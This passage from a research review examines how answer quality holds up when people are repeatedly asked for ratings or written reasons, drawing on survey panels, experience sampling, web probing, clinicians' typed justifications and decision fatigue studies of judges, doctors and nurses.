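These results should be read with caution because between 36% and 47% of the participants had dropped out by the last wave. The participants also all came from a commercial survey panel, so many had probably learned their shortcuts before the experiment began. Since both groups had plenty of general survey experience, comparing them in the last wave can't show its effects.

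Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, report a much more intensive experiment in the German Internet Panel at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Panel members normally got a survey every two months. The panel invited 5,598 randomly chosen members to an extra ten-minute survey every week for 16 weeks, while 799 continued as before. About two thirds of each weekly questionnaire repeated earlier questions, sometimes with small changes.

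The extra weekly surveys had only minor effects on how people answered the regular ones, and only on questions related to the weekly topics. Invitations to the weekly surveys didn't drive many people away, although those invited were less likely to take part in three of the next ten regular surveys. Cornesse and colleagues compared people's answers and did not measure straightlining or speeding. But if the weekly surveys had made a large share of people careless, their answers to unrelated questions would probably have changed too.

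*Respondent Conditioning in Online Panel Surveys* (2016) reports similar results from two experiments that switched the order of questionnaires in an online panel and used weights to correct for dropout. Experience with surveys improved answers slightly, if at all, and didn't make them worse.

### Do people remember that "yes" takes longer?

Filter questions are a good test of whether people carry a shortcut from one survey to the next, because people can learn the shortcut from a single survey. *Motivated Underreporting* (Eckman and Kreuter, 2013) documents an experiment that the LISS panel ran in April 2012 and repeated in May. Each month, the panel randomly assigned each member one of three arrangements of filters and follow-ups. A member who learned in April that answering "yes" brings more questions could use that knowledge in May, even if she now got all the filters before any follow-ups.

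Bach and Eckman saw no worsening in these data from one month to the next. This is evidence against rapid learning between surveys, but it covers only one repetition. The panel was also about five years old, and long-standing members may already have known that a "yes" would lead to more questions.

Earlier research is mixed on whether people who are surveyed again change their answers to avoid follow-up questions. Toepoel and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which people reported fewer difficulties with daily activities when asked again. The researchers suspected that people had learned in the first round that each difficulty they reported led to more questions. Cornesse and colleagues describe a more recent experiment in which people answered up to 49 questions about their friends and acquaintances, and some people took the survey twice in little more than a month. Those people didn't name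 fewer friends and acquaintances the second time, although doing so would have meant fewer questions.

### Several questionnaires a day

Experience sampling resembles a working day with reasoning prompts more closely than a panel does, because the same short questionnaire keeps interrupting people while they are doing something else. However, unlike workers who must give a reason before a decision goes through, participants can ignore a prompt when they are busy.

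Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, ran two experiments on students in Germany. In the first, 313 students got either three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Those who got nine rated the burden of the study higher, at 2.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.0 for those who got three. But they answered almost the same share of their questionnaires (68% compared with 71%), and their mood ratings varied about as much from one questionnaire to the next.

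In the second experiment, 282 students got three questionnaires a day for 14 days, with either 33 or 82 items each. The short version took under two minutes and the long one almost four. The students rated the two versions as about equally burdensome, and the difference in the share they answered (75% for the short version, 72% for the long) was again not significant. But their mood ratings varied less with the long version. The variance of each person's ratings around their own average was 1.00, compared with 1.19 for the short version.

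The link between mood and behaviour was also weaker in the long version, where a one-point rise in how outgoing people had just been went with a 0.47-point rise in mood, compared with 0.65 points in the short version. Mood ratings more likely became uniform because people put less thought into them than because they guessed less, since less guessing shouldn't weaken the link.

The mood questions came near the end of the questionnaire, and the questions about outgoing behaviour came at the beginning. Answers to the early questions lost less variation, and the loss wasn't significant. This looks like an effect of item position within a four-minute questionnaire. Outright contradictions were very rare in both versions. The researchers removed only 26 of 8,611 questionnaires for inconsistent answers, 14 of them short ones.

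In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden, compliance*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues gave 163 Belgian students a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for 14 days. The longer questionnaire raised the burden that students reported at each prompt by 0.62 points and lowered the attention they said they paid to it by 0.24 points, both on seven-point scales. For a woman prompted three times a day, it lowered the estimated chance of completing a questionnaire from 89% to 84%. The number of prompts a day had no clear effect on any of these measures.

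Students answer 180 questions a day whether they get 30 items six times or 60 items three times. According to these results, the six short questionnaires are less of a burden than the three long ones.

The two teams disagree about whether more prompts increase the burden, possibly because they paid students differently. Eisele and colleagues paid €40, €60 or €80 depending on the number of prompts, while Hasselhorn and colleagues paid both groups the same. The teams also disagree about whether longer questionnaires increase the burden. Hasselhorn and colleagues point out that their students had 45 minutes to start a questionnaire, while Eisele's students in Belgium had only 90 seconds, so a prompt was more likely to catch the Belgian students at a bad moment.

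### A second look at the same students

Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025) later re-analysed the Belgian data in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design on careless and insufficient effort responding* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about careless answers. They estimated when students were answering carelessly from the time spent on each screen. By this measure, more prompts a day led to more careless answers, but longer questionnaires did not.

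| Outcome | More prompts a day | More items per questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Burden, Hasselhorn and colleagues | Higher | No clear change |
| Burden, Eisele and colleagues | No clear change | Higher |
| Share of questionnaires completed, Hasselhorn and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
| Share of questionnaires completed, Eisele and colleagues | No clear change | Lower |
| Attention by students' own account, Eisele and colleagues | No clear change | Lower |
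| Careless answers by screen time, Ulitzsch and colleagues | More | No clear change |

Ulitzsch and colleagues suggest that people save effort in different ways. A student who gets long questionnaires may skip some of them, while one who gets frequent questionnaires may answer every time but rush. Practice is another possible explanation. A student prompted nine times a day for two weeks has up to 126 chances to learn the questionnaire, compared with 42 for a student prompted three times a day. Practised students may answer quickly but carefully, and even a model designed to distinguish such answers from careless ones could misclassify them.

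Another problem is that the new measure was hardly related to students' own reports of their attention, to attention checks or to missed prompts. Pihlajamäki and colleagues (2026) also found few links, all of them weak, when they compared four indicators of carelessness in community, student and clinical samples. The indicators may detect different kinds of carelessness, or some may not detect carelessness at all.

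The attention checks in the Belgian study suggest that only a few students answered without reading. On four days, students got an extra item with the instruction to choose "not at all". Ten students accounted for all 19 failures in 528 checks. Two of the four who failed more than once were in the group with nine long questionnaires a day, as were both students who quit the study. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the heaviest schedule may have been too demanding for some students, even though the average student coped.

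### From the first prompt to the fiftieth

People answer faster as an experience sampling study goes on, and they speed up most quickly at the start. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, a review of how such data change over time, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) present response times from 706 American adults who answered up to 42 prompts in a week. Times fell by 32% over the week, most steeply during the first nine prompts, or about a day and a half. Practice would produce this pattern.

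Carelessness probably explains some of the faster answers later in a study. In another study that Stone and colleagues cite, the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in seven days. In a third, teenagers' reports of their time on social media agreed less and less with objective measurements as the study went on. This falling agreement is stronger evidence of declining quality than faster answers are, though carelessness may not be its only cause. Stone and colleagues stress that such changes can occur in repeated surveys but don't always.

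The first answers aren't always the best baseline. In several studies in the review, people reported more negative feelings at the start than later, for no apparent reason. If those early reports are too high, the later ones could be more accurate. People may also come to understand a question differently after answering it many times.

In the Belgian study, the estimated chance that a woman given three short questionnaires a day would complete one fell from 91% on the first day to 84% on the last. Yet students reported no more burden at the end than at the beginning, and on average said they were paying about as much attention. In interviews afterwards, some said the questions had become boring after the first few days, while others said they had got used to the interruptions. These opposite experiences may cancel out in the average. Students could also skip a questionnaire when they didn't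 feel like answering carefully, which would keep up the quality of the ones they completed.

*Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* tracks how people switch between attentive and careless answering from one prompt to the next. Its model classifies about 8% of the completed questionnaires as careless. Participants who answered one questionnaire carelessly had a 91% chance of answering the next one carelessly if they felt burdened by the number of prompts, and a 63% chance if they did not.

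These figures imply that a careless spell lasts about 11 prompts on average for people who feel burdened and fewer than three for everyone else. But burdened people became careless less often, with a 1% chance at each prompt compared with 4% for the others. The rounded figures imply that both groups would answer about one questionnaire in ten carelessly in the long run. But the study links burden to a higher chance of carelessness overall, and rounding may hide some of that difference.

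### What recovers between sessions

People seem to feel less burdened soon after prompts become less frequent. Hasselhorn and colleagues swapped the two groups in their frequency experiment after the first week. Based on their model, burden ratings fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 among students who went from nine prompts a day to three, and rose to about 2.9 among those who went from three to nine. The 1.6 is lower than the 2.0 given by students who started with three prompts, and the 2.9 is higher than the 2.6 given by those who started with nine, so people seem to judge the burden partly by what they are used to.

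Careless answering appears to carry over from one day to the next. In the re-analysis by Ulitzsch and colleagues, carelessness increased more steeply from day to day when students got more prompts, but not more steeply within each day. This pattern fits a growing lack of interest, or a habit of clicking through, better than it fits tiredness from the extra prompts, which would make carelessness climb faster during the day and fall back by morning. Pihlajamäki and colleagues also found evidence that carelessness increases over days, although it shifted within days as well.

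Straightlining rose in the LISS panel even though identical questions were a year apart, but members had no long break from surveys because they answered other ones every month. Schonlau and Toepoel cite research in which conditioning usually appears when surveys are a month or less apart, and rarely when they are more than a year apart. In the German experiment with six waves, however, satisficing was no more likely to increase with monthly surveys than with surveys every three months.

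A direct test of recovery would stop the prompts for a few days and then restart them. Neither experience sampling experiment included such a break, so they can't show whether rest alone would make people careful again, or how long that would take.

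## Do people keep giving good reasons when asked for them repeatedly?

People can answer most questions in panels and experience sampling studies with one click on a rating scale, but a reasoning prompt requires them to write a sentence or two. The nearest survey equivalent is a probe such as "Please explain why you have chosen 'agree'". Researchers use these probes mainly to test draft questionnaires, since the explanations show whether people understood a question as intended. They used to ask them in interviews but now often put them in web forms, where nobody can follow up on an answer like "no idea".

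### What counts as a productive answer

In *Asking probing questions in web surveys*, Behr, Kaczmirek and colleagues (2012) put three of these probes to 1,023 members of two German online panels. Each probe followed a statement about family life, such as that a working mother can have just as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who doesn't work. The questionnaire had 33 closed questions and six open ones, and half the respondents finished it within about 10 to 12 minutes.

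The researchers counted an answer as productive unless it fell into one of seven groups:

- an empty box
- meaningless characters, such as "fgh"
- "don't know"
- "don't know" with a reason, such as lack of experience
- an explicit refusal
- words without content, such as "why not?" or "because it is like that"
- an answer that nobody could interpret, such as "equal shares" as an explanation of the rating about working mothers

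An answer that only repeated the rating ("because I fully agree") counted as having no content. The answer "just do", which the woman typed at item 95, would also have counted as having no content.

By this standard, 82% of answers were productive for a statement about sharing housework, 79% for one about children limiting their parents' freedom and 73% for the one about working mothers. Productive answers averaged 19 to 22 words. The researchers acknowledge that the standard is lenient. Any intelligible reason passes, however weak, so the share of good reasons must be lower.

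Some people saw the original statement and their own rating above the text box, while others saw only a request to give reasons for their previous answer. The second group's odds of giving a productive answer were about half as high. A probe that asked for "reasons for your opinion" did no better than one that named the rating, although the researchers had expected that naming it would tempt people to repeat it.

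### A small loss with each probe

Behr and colleagues rotated the blocks of questions, so the same probe could come first or after as many as five others. With each earlier probe, the odds of a productive answer fell by about 12% (an odds ratio of 0.883). A person with an 80% chance of giving a productive answer to the first probe (odds of 4 to 1) would have about a 78% chance after one earlier probe (3.5 to 1) and a 68% chance after five (2.1 to 1).

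The share of productive answers in the whole sample falls more slowly than that. About 71% of the variation in productive answers was between people, so many respondents would nearly always explain themselves and some almost never would, and one more probe changes little for either group. A rough conversion that allows for these differences gives a loss of about one percentage point per probe, or five to six points after five probes.

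The probes may not be responsible for all of this. People who reached a probe late had usually answered more rating questions too, and the experiment didn't vary the two separately.

People who still gave productive answers wrote about 0.4 more words with each probe, which Behr and colleagues call a warming-up effect. The increase could also arise if the people who write least are the first to stop answering. Suppose eight people write 22 words each and two write 12, for an average of 20. If those two stop answering, the average rises by two words, about the same as the increase over five probes, even though nobody has written more. The researchers' model partly compares each person's answers with their own other answers, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

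### Thirteen probes or twenty-one

Neuert and Lenzner (2021), in *Effects of the Number of Open-Ended Probing Questions on Response Quality*, asked 240 people in Germany the same 26 questions about safety in their neighbourhood. They gave 120 of them 13 open-ended probes and the other 120 people 21, then compared answers to the 13 probes that both groups received.

| Measure | 13 probes | 21 probes |
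|---|---|---|
| No answer, refusal or "don't know" | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| Uninterpretable, out of the remaining answers | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Words per probe | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Seconds per probe | 37.7 | 42.6 |
| Quit before the end | 13.0% | 18.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. (The dropout figures follow the paper's text, 27 of 147 people in the long version and 18 of 138 in the short one. A table in the paper mistakenly swaps them.) In both versions, about 71% of answers were usable and people mentioned largely the same topics. They rated the two questionnaires as equally good.

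The two versions differ less than their totals of 13 and 21 probes suggest. The extra probes were spread through the long version, so the first three shared probes had the same position in both versions, and only the last came a full eight places later. On average, a shared probe came three and a half places later in the long version. If the share of productive answers fell by one percentage point per probe, as it did in the study by Behr and colleagues, it should be only three or four points lower for the shared probes in the long version.

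The experiment could easily have missed a difference that small. Even if we treat every answer as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points less nonresponse in the long version to nearly 4 points more. The real uncertainty is greater because each person gave up to 13 of the answers. For dropouts, Luebker (2021) calculates in *How Much is a Box?* that if the true rates were 13.0% and 18.4%, an experiment of this size would have had a 21% chance of finding a significant difference.

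Nonresponse rose during both versions. It ranged from 12% to 24% on individual probes in the short version and from 11% to 28% in the long one. Everyone got the questions in the same order, so the later topics may have been harder to write about. But if topics were the only reason, nonresponse to the same probe should be equal in both versions. From the eighth shared probe onward, it was higher in the long version on five of the six probes. None of these differences was significant on its own, but they are consistent with nonresponse building up slowly with the number of probes.

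The volunteers also had better reasons than most people to keep writing. The researchers told them at the start that they were testing the questionnaire and would use their comments to improve it. On Krosnick's account, knowing this should have motivated them. The long version paid €2.00 and the short one €1.50, so the pay roughly kept up with the announced length. Neuert and Lenzner point out that some online panels also make payment or future invitations depend on the quality of answers.

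Some of the least willing people had left by then. Most dropouts happened on the first pages, and in the long version more people left at the page with the first probe than at any other page after the demographic questions. They seem to have left when they saw that they would have to write, rather than after growing tired of writing. An employee who dislikes writing reasons can't leave so easily, so her answers would stay in the average.

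### Why word counts can mislead

The word counts in these two studies show no sign of decline, unlike those in Galesic and Bosnjak's experiment. Behr and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Oudejans and Christian in which people also wrote fewer words as they progressed through a survey. Neuert and Lenzner describe the same result as a drop in word count with each additional open question. Both descriptions can be true, since people who are further along have usually answered more open questions. But they suggest different remedies, because a shorter survey would help if progress through the survey matters, while removing some open questions would be enough if those are the problem.

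Answer length may not be the best measure of quality. *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality* (Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann, 2020) examines an open question that asked 32,494 respondents across 29 German web surveys to name the most important political problem facing the country. A single word, such as "unemployment", is a good answer to that question. On average, 88% of the answers were interpretable.

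When the question came later, people answered faster and gave fewer interpretable answers, but their answers were not significantly shorter, so measuring length alone would have missed the effect of position. Among people with little interest in politics, the estimated share of interpretable answers was about 8 percentage points lower at the latest position than at the earliest, and answer times were about 36% shorter.

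This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the question's position varied only between surveys. The surveys with a late question may have differed in other ways, and most of the 29 had it fairly early. The estimate for length is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a fifth. Still, the loss of interpretable answers is in the same direction as the result from Behr and colleagues, who varied the position within a survey.

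### The cost of a single box

Luebker tested a probe on visitors to a German salary comparison site. Unlike members of online panels, who are usually paid, these visitors had not come to answer survey questions. After they entered details about their job, and before they saw their results, the site asked whether they would recommend their occupation to a young person. Between December 2019 and March 2020, it randomly assigned 22,306 visitors to one of three versions of this question. One had no probe, one had a small text box directly below the ratings, and one showed the same box on the next page. The box was optional and asked only for a few keywords.

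| | No box | Box beside the rating | Box on the next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to skip the rating | 16.6% | 42.0% | 17.5% |
| Left the site's questionnaire | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Wrote a meaningful comment | – | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Putting the comment box beside the rating raised the share of people who skipped the rating by 25 percentage points, even though they could have rated and left the box empty. The site lost about 3.7 ratings for every meaningful comment it gained. Putting the box on the next page could not affect the rating, which people had already given, and led to only about 0.2 extra departures per comment.

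Only about 7% of these visitors to the salary site wrote anything meaningful, compared with 73% to 82% in the study by Behr and colleagues. The panels paid people to answer, while the site's visitors were waiting for information that a comment wouldn't improve. Someone who wants to finish a decision and move on to the next case is in a similar position to those visitors, except that she can't skip a required prompt.

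If people can't skip a text box, many of them fill it with something useless. Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, asked 2,184 people in Germany to rate their life, their relationship and their health, and then to say what they had been thinking of. Anyone who tried to leave a box empty saw a message that the question was very important. Only about 5% of those who got text boxes triggered this message, but 20% to 35% of the written answers to each question had no usable content, so most of the useless answers must have come from people who typed something.

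Other people in Hadler's experiment got a list of possible reasons to tick, and only 2% to 4% of their answers were unusable. They also gave more reasons on two of the three questions. Ticking takes little effort, so a list may keep the response rate high through many repetitions. But it suggests reasons people may not have had in mind, and a tick is as hard to interpret as a fast rating.

Hadler also had half the people explain each rating straight after giving it, and the other half only after all three ratings and ten unrelated questions. The delay raised the share of unusable written answers from 20% to 25% for life satisfaction, but had no clear effect for the other two topics. People who explained their life satisfaction in writing after the delay were also more likely to draw on the questions they had answered in between. They may have been working out a plausible reason instead of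 remembering their original one, so an articulate explanation does not prove that the person thought of it while deciding.

### Doctors who must justify a prescription

When doctors in some American clinics order a drug or test that guidelines advise against, an alert prompts them to cancel the order or type a justification, which then appears in the patient's record for colleagues to see. If they leave the box empty, the record shows that they gave no justification. Researchers call this accountable justification.

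Meeker and colleagues published the main randomised trial in 2016. It tested the method on antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, alongside two other interventions. One suggested alternative treatments, and the other, peer comparison, told clinicians how their prescribing compared with the best performers'. All clinicians first took a short course on the guidelines. According to a 2020 systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with typed justifications than without them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

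A smaller pilot trial had found no such effect. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, published in the same year, Persell and colleagues analysed about 3,000 visits in the year before the interventions and another 3,000 during them. Prescribing for infections that antibiotics don't help dropped from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole trial, but it fell no further among clinicians who had to type justifications than among the others. The review gives an odds ratio of 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt might have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of an inappropriate prescription. With so few such prescriptions left, the pilot had little chance of detecting an effect. The course on guidelines, or just being in a study, may have been enough to change most clinicians' behaviour.

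The interventions in the main trial lasted 18 months, and the researchers checked prescribing again a year after they ended. Medical Xpress (2017) reports these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Typed justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control clinics | About 14% | About 12% |

After 18 months, clinicians who had to type justifications were still prescribing far fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the control clinics, so the prompt had not completely lost its effect. A year after the prompt was removed, the gap had shrunk from about 8 percentage points to about 2. Roughly two thirds of that change came from these clinicians prescribing more again, and the rest came from improvement in the control clinics. Of the three interventions, only peer comparison still had a significant effect by then,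 according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

According to Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggest that peer comparison lasted longer because careful prescribing had become part of clinicians' self-image, while the other method relied on prompts in the records system. The trial didn't test this explanation. The effect of peer comparison can also fade. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, a 2024 study of 29 practices, prescribing for respiratory illnesses fell from 35.2% to 23.0% during a programme of education and feedback. It rose to 28.9% after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the improvement, but the study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

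The rebound suggests that the prompt to write justifications worked mainly while it was in place and did little to change how clinicians reason about antibiotics. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, said that clinics might do well to keep the interventions permanently.

### What the doctors wrote

The antibiotic trials measured prescriptions, not the quality of the justifications. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examines 560 justifications that 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago wrote during three pilot studies in 2019. The alerts that prompted them concerned opioids, risky drug combinations in older people, and unnecessary tests for older people. By 2022, larger trials were testing the method on opioids and on the care of older people, and another was testing it on hospital ventilator settings.

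The justifications averaged 29 characters, or about five words. Many named only a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety". Others gave some context, such as that the patient had already tried other drugs. Some mentioned a conversation with the patient, sometimes with the single word "discussed". Clinicians also commonly wrote a version of "benefits outweigh risk", which would fit almost any prescription. One clinician wrote only that he or she was covering for a colleague.

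Three physicians rated each justification on a nine-point scale from clearly appropriate to clearly inappropriate. They had to discuss 70% of the justifications before agreeing on a category, and they classified 65% as uncertain. In about a third of cases, clinicians had gone ahead with the order without writing a justification. They were most likely to write one in response to alerts about opioids (76%) and least likely to do so for alerts about tests for older people (21%).

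These ratings don't show that the clinicians reasoned badly, because the reviewing physicians saw only the typed text. The clinicians also had the patient in front of them and the rest of the record on the screen. For a colleague who opens the same record, "anxiety" may be enough explanation. The reviewers would have needed the records as well to judge the decisions.

Fatigue from repetition is also an unlikely explanation for such short answers. The figures imply about 870 alerts for 56 clinicians, or about 16 each over a period of up to 11 months. The clinicians were busy when the alerts appeared, but they weren't writing dozens of justifications a day. The researchers didn't compare early justifications with later ones, so it's unknown whether they got shorter, though they were already too short to shrink much.

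### How a prompt can work when its text is poor

The antibiotic prompt apparently changed what doctors prescribed, even though the justifications from similar prompts are mostly too thin to show whether a decision was sound. Both findings can hold because doctors who decide not to prescribe don't write a justification. Suppose 100 patients have infections that antibiotics don't help. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to 14 of them without the prompt and to 6 with it, roughly the rates in the control and justification groups at the end of the trial. In the other eight cases, the doctor reconsiders, cancels the order and writes nothing. All the text comes from the six cases in which the prompt failed to change the decision, so it can't be used to judge the eight decisions that improved. In those six cases, some doctors will have had a good reason specific to the patient, and others will have typed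 whatever let them continue.

The Chicago researchers describe several ways the prompt could have this effect. It slows the doctor down and may lead her to think again. It makes the order feel like a departure from normal practice. She may also worry about what colleagues will think of a weak reason. None of these requires her to write a good reason, and she may cancel the order because she can't think of one.

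The effort of typing may itself deter people. Luebker's text box was optional, but it still led a quarter of visitors to avoid the rating next to it. In the clinics, only one choice came with a text box, and the doctor could avoid it by cancelling the order. Cancelling was usually the better decision, so even a doctor who cancelled just to avoid typing usually helped the patient.

Clinicians may find other ways to avoid the box. In the pilot on tests for older people, the alert didn't appear if the record already listed certain diagnoses or symptoms. The researchers suggest that clinicians could learn to enter these first, much as survey respondents learn that answering "no" to a filter question saves time. This would make the record more accurate only if the entries were true, and less accurate otherwise. Doctors could also make a prescribing rate look better than it is by recording a different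 diagnosis to justify the same antibiotic. But this can't explain the whole improvement in the antibiotic pilot, because prescribing for all respiratory infections together fell from 38.7% to 24.2%.

The quality of the written reasons matters more when someone needs them later, for example to find out why a decision went wrong. A manager who wants fewer bad decisions might accept a prompt that collects "anxiety" and "discussed", as long as the decisions improve, but an auditor with only those words would learn very little.

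With the antibiotic prompt, a person could avoid typing a reason by making the better decision. A prompt that requires a reason for every decision loses that advantage. It can still make her stop and think, and she may still care what a reader will think of her reasons, but she can save effort only by writing less or writing the same thing each time.

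## Do professionals decide worse, or ignore more prompts, as a working day goes on?

The Chicago clinicians who typed "anxiety" or "discussed" saw only about 16 alerts each over several months, so their justifications can't show how a full day of decisions affects people. Two other lines of research are more relevant, one on decision fatigue (the idea that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones) and one on alert fatigue (the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many). The subjects in both are professionals doing real work, which they can't abandon halfway as survey respondents can.

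### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence of decision fatigue. It examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, most of them for parole. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by food breaks. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break, the share returned to about 65%.

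Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts averaged 90 and 47 words respectively. A tired judge could therefore save effort by refusing a prisoner's request. When the analysis included both the number of cases and the minutes since the last break, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This hints that making decisions tires judges more than the passing of time does, but the two measures were so closely correlated (0.72) that their effects are hard to separate.

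Many readers thought the effect was too large to be true. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens points out that this is about as large as the height difference between Dutch men and women. He argues that if hunger affected the mind that strongly, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45, and the effect would be obvious without a study.

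The order of the cases also raised doubts. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they allowed for this.

Glöckner proposes that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern by managing her time. Suppose she avoids starting a long case right before lunch. Short cases, which are mostly refusals, then fill the end of the session, and the long case she put off comes first after the break. In his example, with five minutes left, 12% of cases ending in a grant and 46% of those ending in a refusal would still fit. Judges granted about 36% of all requests, so about 13% of the cases that still fit would end in a grant.

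Those percentages imply that the length of cases had a standard deviation of about 2 minutes, but in the real hearings it was about 5. With the real spread, about 32% of favourable and 48% of unfavourable cases would fit, and 27% of the cases that fit would end in a grant. The judge would also need some idea of how long the next case would take. When Glöckner removed that foresight from his simulation, the drop shrank to roughly 15%, and it appeared only because he followed the original researchers in leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session. Time management could explain part of the decline, but probably not a fall to almost zero.

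Newer data suggest that the decline is real but smaller. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole setting. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. After adjusting for the prisoner, the judge and other factors, the chance of parole fell by 1.4 percentage points with each later place in the session, so the tenth prisoner's chance would be about 12 points lower than the first's.

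Officials told the researchers that the prison service had set the order of prisoners at random. Eleven of the twelve characteristics the researchers checked were unrelated to a prisoner's place in the session. The exception was having a lawyer, but this didn't seem to explain the decline. Several tests of Glöckner's explanation gave it little support. The new analysis leaves out postponed rulings, which became more common late in a session. The original study counted them as refusals, so the two studies measure slightly different declines.

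Different rulings later in a session aren't necessarily worse, since the lenient early decisions could have been the mistakes. Meier and colleagues have some evidence on this from data on who later returned to prison. Each later place in the session raised the chance of return by about 0.9 percentage points. They attribute this to the extra time these prisoners spent behind bars, which would mean the additional refusals did harm.

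### Does self-control run out?

Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that repeated rulings had depleted the judges' mental resources. This explanation comes from ego depletion, the theory, popularized by the psychologist Roy Baumeister, that self-control relies on a limited supply. Resisting an impulse or making a hard choice is supposed to use up some of that supply, and rest, or in some versions sugar, to restore it. In a typical experiment, researchers give one group a task that demands self-control and another group an easy one, then compare how both do on a second demanding task. In one study that Danziger and colleagues cite, people were less able to tolerate pain after making a series of choices between consumer goods.

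The theory has done badly in larger tests. Glöckner describes a replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. An earlier review of published experiments had put the effect somewhere between −0.10 and 0.25, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

An effect of 0.04 is almost nothing. A person picked at random from the depleted group would do worse than one picked at random from the other group about 51% of the time. With an effect as large as the original parole result, that figure would be about 92%.

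This is strong evidence against a store of self-control that a short laboratory task can drain, but weaker evidence about a day of hearings, which is far longer. Performance at work could also decline without ego depletion. On the opportunity-cost account, a judge at her twelfth case may have as much mental capacity as ever but would rather have lunch than start another file.

### Doctors late in the day

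Studies of doctors usually report much smaller changes than the parole study did. Jeffrey Linder examined 21,867 primary care visits for respiratory infections. According to HealthDay's *Docs more likely to prescribe unneeded antibiotics later in day* (2014), prescribing rose through the morning and again through the afternoon, and about 5% more patients got antibiotics at the end of a session than at the beginning.

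Patient Care's *Antibiotic Prescriptions for ARIs More Likely at Day’s End* describes a similar study that separated illnesses for which antibiotics can be appropriate from those for which they are not. In the last hour of a session, prescribing was 3.0 percentage points higher for the inappropriate diagnoses (50.6% compared with 47.6%) and 2.4 points higher for the appropriate ones. Doctors seem to have become slightly more willing to prescribe to everybody, while distinguishing the two kinds of illness about as well as before.

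Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, reasoned that a tired doctor takes the easier option. They expected prescriptions of antibiotics, opioids and sedatives such as benzodiazepines to rise as doctors tired, because it is often easier to give patients what they came for. They expected prescriptions of statins and osteoporosis drugs to fall, because these prevent future illness and it is easier not to bring them up. They tested these predictions on 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian general practitioners.

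The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 8.7% higher fifteen patients further into the day. The odds were about 21% lower for statins and 25% lower for osteoporosis drugs. These changes are modest in absolute terms. Starting from the average rates, antibiotic prescriptions would rise from about 12.1% of consultations to 13.0%, and statin prescriptions would fall from 3.6% to 2.9%. Opioid prescriptions didn't change, and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell slightly instead of rising, so the prediction held for three of the five drug types.

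A change in the mix of patients over the day can explain why antibiotic prescriptions rose while statin prescriptions fell, but a general tendency to prescribe more or less can't. People with long-term conditions may book the first appointments, while someone who wakes up with a sore throat takes whatever is left in the afternoon. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and several other characteristics, but not for the reason for their visit.

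### A test with the rules fixed in advance

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, to avoid this problem. They used calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses use a five-point scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. The journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most interesting result.

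In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and the phone system assigns calls to both groups essentially at random. The nurses finishing their shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those starting had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about 4. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. They expected tired nurses to give higher, safer ratings and to more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

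| | Late in shift compared with early | Before a break compared with after |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of choosing the usual rating | 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) |
| Urgency rating, in standard deviations | 0.05 higher (0.00 to 0.10 higher) | 0.04 lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) |

*The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals.*

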